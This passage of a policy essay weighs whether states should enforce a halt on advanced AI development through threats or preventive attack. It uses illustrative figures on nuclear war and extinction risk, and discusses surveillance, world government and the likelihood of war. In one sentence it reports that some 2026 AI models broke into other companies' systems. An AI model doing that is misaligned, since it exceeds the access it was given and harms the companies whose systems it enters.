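A state could claim to be protecting the world when it is really protecting its lead. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that states are more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from getting one. A state defending its monopoly already has AGI, so it could hardly object to the technology itself, but it could say that nobody else would handle it safely.

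Some American proposals mix the two motives. Stokes advises preparing both to stop China's AGI project and to steal its results. That makes sense for a state in a competition, but a state that thought the technology would kill everyone wouldn't want a copy.

A sincere enforcer would have stopped its own training, opened its own sites to the same inspectors and promised to end the pressure once the holdout complied. Agreement from a rival would be even better evidence of sincerity. If the United States and China both said that a third country's project was dangerous, neither could easily be using the claim against the other. But the third country might still suspect them both of trying to preserve their lead. Indian officials, for example, have long criticised the Non-Proliferation Treaty for preserving the advantage of the established nuclear powers.

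### Surveillance and world government

A halt lasting decades would need enforcement throughout, unlike an airstrike, which is over in a day. Barnett argues that this would probably take a world government, and that creating one might mean going to war with countries that didn't want to join. He compares the problem to tax havens. Governments broadly agree that they would collect more if every country kept its taxes up, but some countries always gain by undercutting the others. A country that broke an AI ban could gain much more, and Barnett thinks it might become richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined.

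Training also gets cheaper. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, so Barnett estimates that a hardware ban that raised prices by 1,000% might lose its effect after about a decade. Better algorithms often come from small experiments and published ideas, so preventing them would mean policing what researchers write. He tentatively concludes that only a global police state could sustain a halt for more than a few decades. In a scenario he borrows from Bostrom, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers investigate.

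Barnett also fears that a temporary halt would become permanent. In 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months, and the suspension turned into a complete phase-out. Since nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, a government that required proof might never allow training to resume.

This objection is serious for a halt of several decades but weaker for one of five or ten years. During a short halt, inspectors could concentrate on large data centres and chip factories, and inspectors have monitored nuclear plants around the world for half a century without a world government. Barnett also assumes that computing would keep getting cheaper during the halt, but a coalition that controlled the chip factories could slow the fall in price.

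Barnett agrees that if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, it would be worse than a police state. In 2023 he didn't think the evidence was strong enough, partly because GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. That is less reassuring now, because the models of 2026 understand morality at least as well and some still broke into other companies' systems.

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule but think the present course creates more, since AI could give a government mass surveillance, propaganda and a police state without any treaty. A halt should therefore be judged by how much tyranny risk it adds compared with an unrestrained race. Suppose a halt has a 10% chance of producing a permanent tyranny, and that this would be half as bad as extinction. If a race had no chance of producing the same tyranny,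 the halt would have to reduce the risk of extinction by at least five percentage points to make up for it. If a race has a 6% chance, the halt adds only four points of tyranny risk, so it needs to reduce the risk of extinction by only two.

### Threats that never lead to an attack

The best reply to the objections about war is probably that a coalition doesn't have to carry out a threat that works. If a threatened holdout gives way 80% of the time and the coalition attacks otherwise, with the usual 30% chance of success and 10% chance of nuclear war, the policy stops the project 86% of the time and causes a nuclear war 2% of the time. It is worthwhile if stopping the project removes an extinction risk of more than 0.6%, compared with 8.3% for an attack alone. If only 20% of holdouts give way, the threshold is 4.5%.

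If the holdout refuses, the threshold for attacking returns to 8.3%. A government that thinks the project carries a 3% risk therefore has good reason to threaten an attack but not to carry it out. If the holdout knows this, it may defy the threat. The coalition could make the threat more credible by committing itself in advance, but then it might have to fight a war it no longer thought worthwhile. Bertrand Russell's loss of confidence that the Soviet Union would give way shows how quickly the estimate behind such a threat can change.

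Threats also do some harm even when nobody attacks. A threatened state might hide its chips, put its nuclear forces on higher alert or leave the talks.

### A superpower or a small state

The calculation looks quite different if the United States and China are on the same side. The figures below are again illustrative and assume that any nuclear war would kill 2 billion people.

| Holdout | Chance the attack works | Chance of nuclear war | Extinction risk to be removed |
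|---|---|---|---|
| The United States or China | 30% | 10% | 8.3% |
| A smaller state with nuclear weapons | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| A small state without them, opposed by both superpowers | 70% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Scher and colleagues are probably right that such a coalition could bring in or hold back most other developers, which addresses much of the worry about nuclear war. But a weak holdout is also less dangerous. If a small state has a 1% chance of reaching superintelligence, and the chances of losing control and of everyone dying are the same as in the earlier example, its project carries a 0.15% risk of extinction, just under the threshold for even the easiest attack. The coalition would also have time to try to cut off the state's chip supply.

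Some militarily weak states could have a lot of chips, though. The United Arab Emirates obtained access to 500,000 advanced chips a year. If each performs 10^15 useful operations a second, a year's supply could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 33 minutes. American companies operate many of the data centres in the Gulf, so the United States could probably shut off the chips it controls without bombing anything. A country that owned and ran its data centres would be harder to stop.

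For now, there is no coalition that would make enforcement fairly safe, and the state most likely to hold out is one of the two that would have to lead the coalition.

### How likely war is without enforcement

If an unrestrained race could itself cause a preventive war, refusing to enforce a pause isn't safe either. Frelinger and Mueller think an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, seriously endangers American security. Brundage warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

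Analysts disagree widely about how likely war is. Burdette and Demelash judged its probability low in absolute terms in the three scenarios they examined. A revised version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. Patell and Guest place this work at the low extreme of the debate and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high extreme.

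Delaney's estimates fall in between. They imply a 42% chance that China would fear losing nearly all its power and delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage (0.7 × 0.6), and a 17% chance that this would happen and the United States would refuse to back down (0.42 × 0.4). Both figures apply if the United States tries to build superintelligence alone. They also count cyberattacks as sabotage, so the chance of war could be much lower than the 17% chance of a dangerous confrontation.

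Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than its actual capabilities. Karl Mueller points out in the Perry World House collection that a state might attack because it feared a disarming first strike, even if no such strike was technically possible. Import AI, a newsletter, says that advisers who explain to governments how powerful AI could become might help leaders prepare, but might also make them more willing to attack. The effect probably depends on what the advisers emphasise. A leader who fears that AI will escape everyone's control has a reason to stop developing it at home, while one who expects the winner to dominate the world has a reason to race or attack.

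RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. Sarah Kreps, in the Perry World House collection, thinks the long period of ambiguity before AGI is the main danger, and that a faster, more open race might be more stable because states would know what to expect. A faster race might reduce the risk of war, but it would leave less time to solve alignment.

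A war that would have happened anyway shouldn't count against enforcement. If the race carries a 4% chance of nuclear war, an attack that ends the race but carries a 10% chance adds only six percentage points. The extinction risk the attack must remove to be justified then falls from 8.3% to 5%, so attacking the project with a 6% extinction risk would be justified. But an airstrike on one project would be unlikely to end the race. If the rivalry continued, so would its risk of war, and the threshold would return to at least 8.3%.
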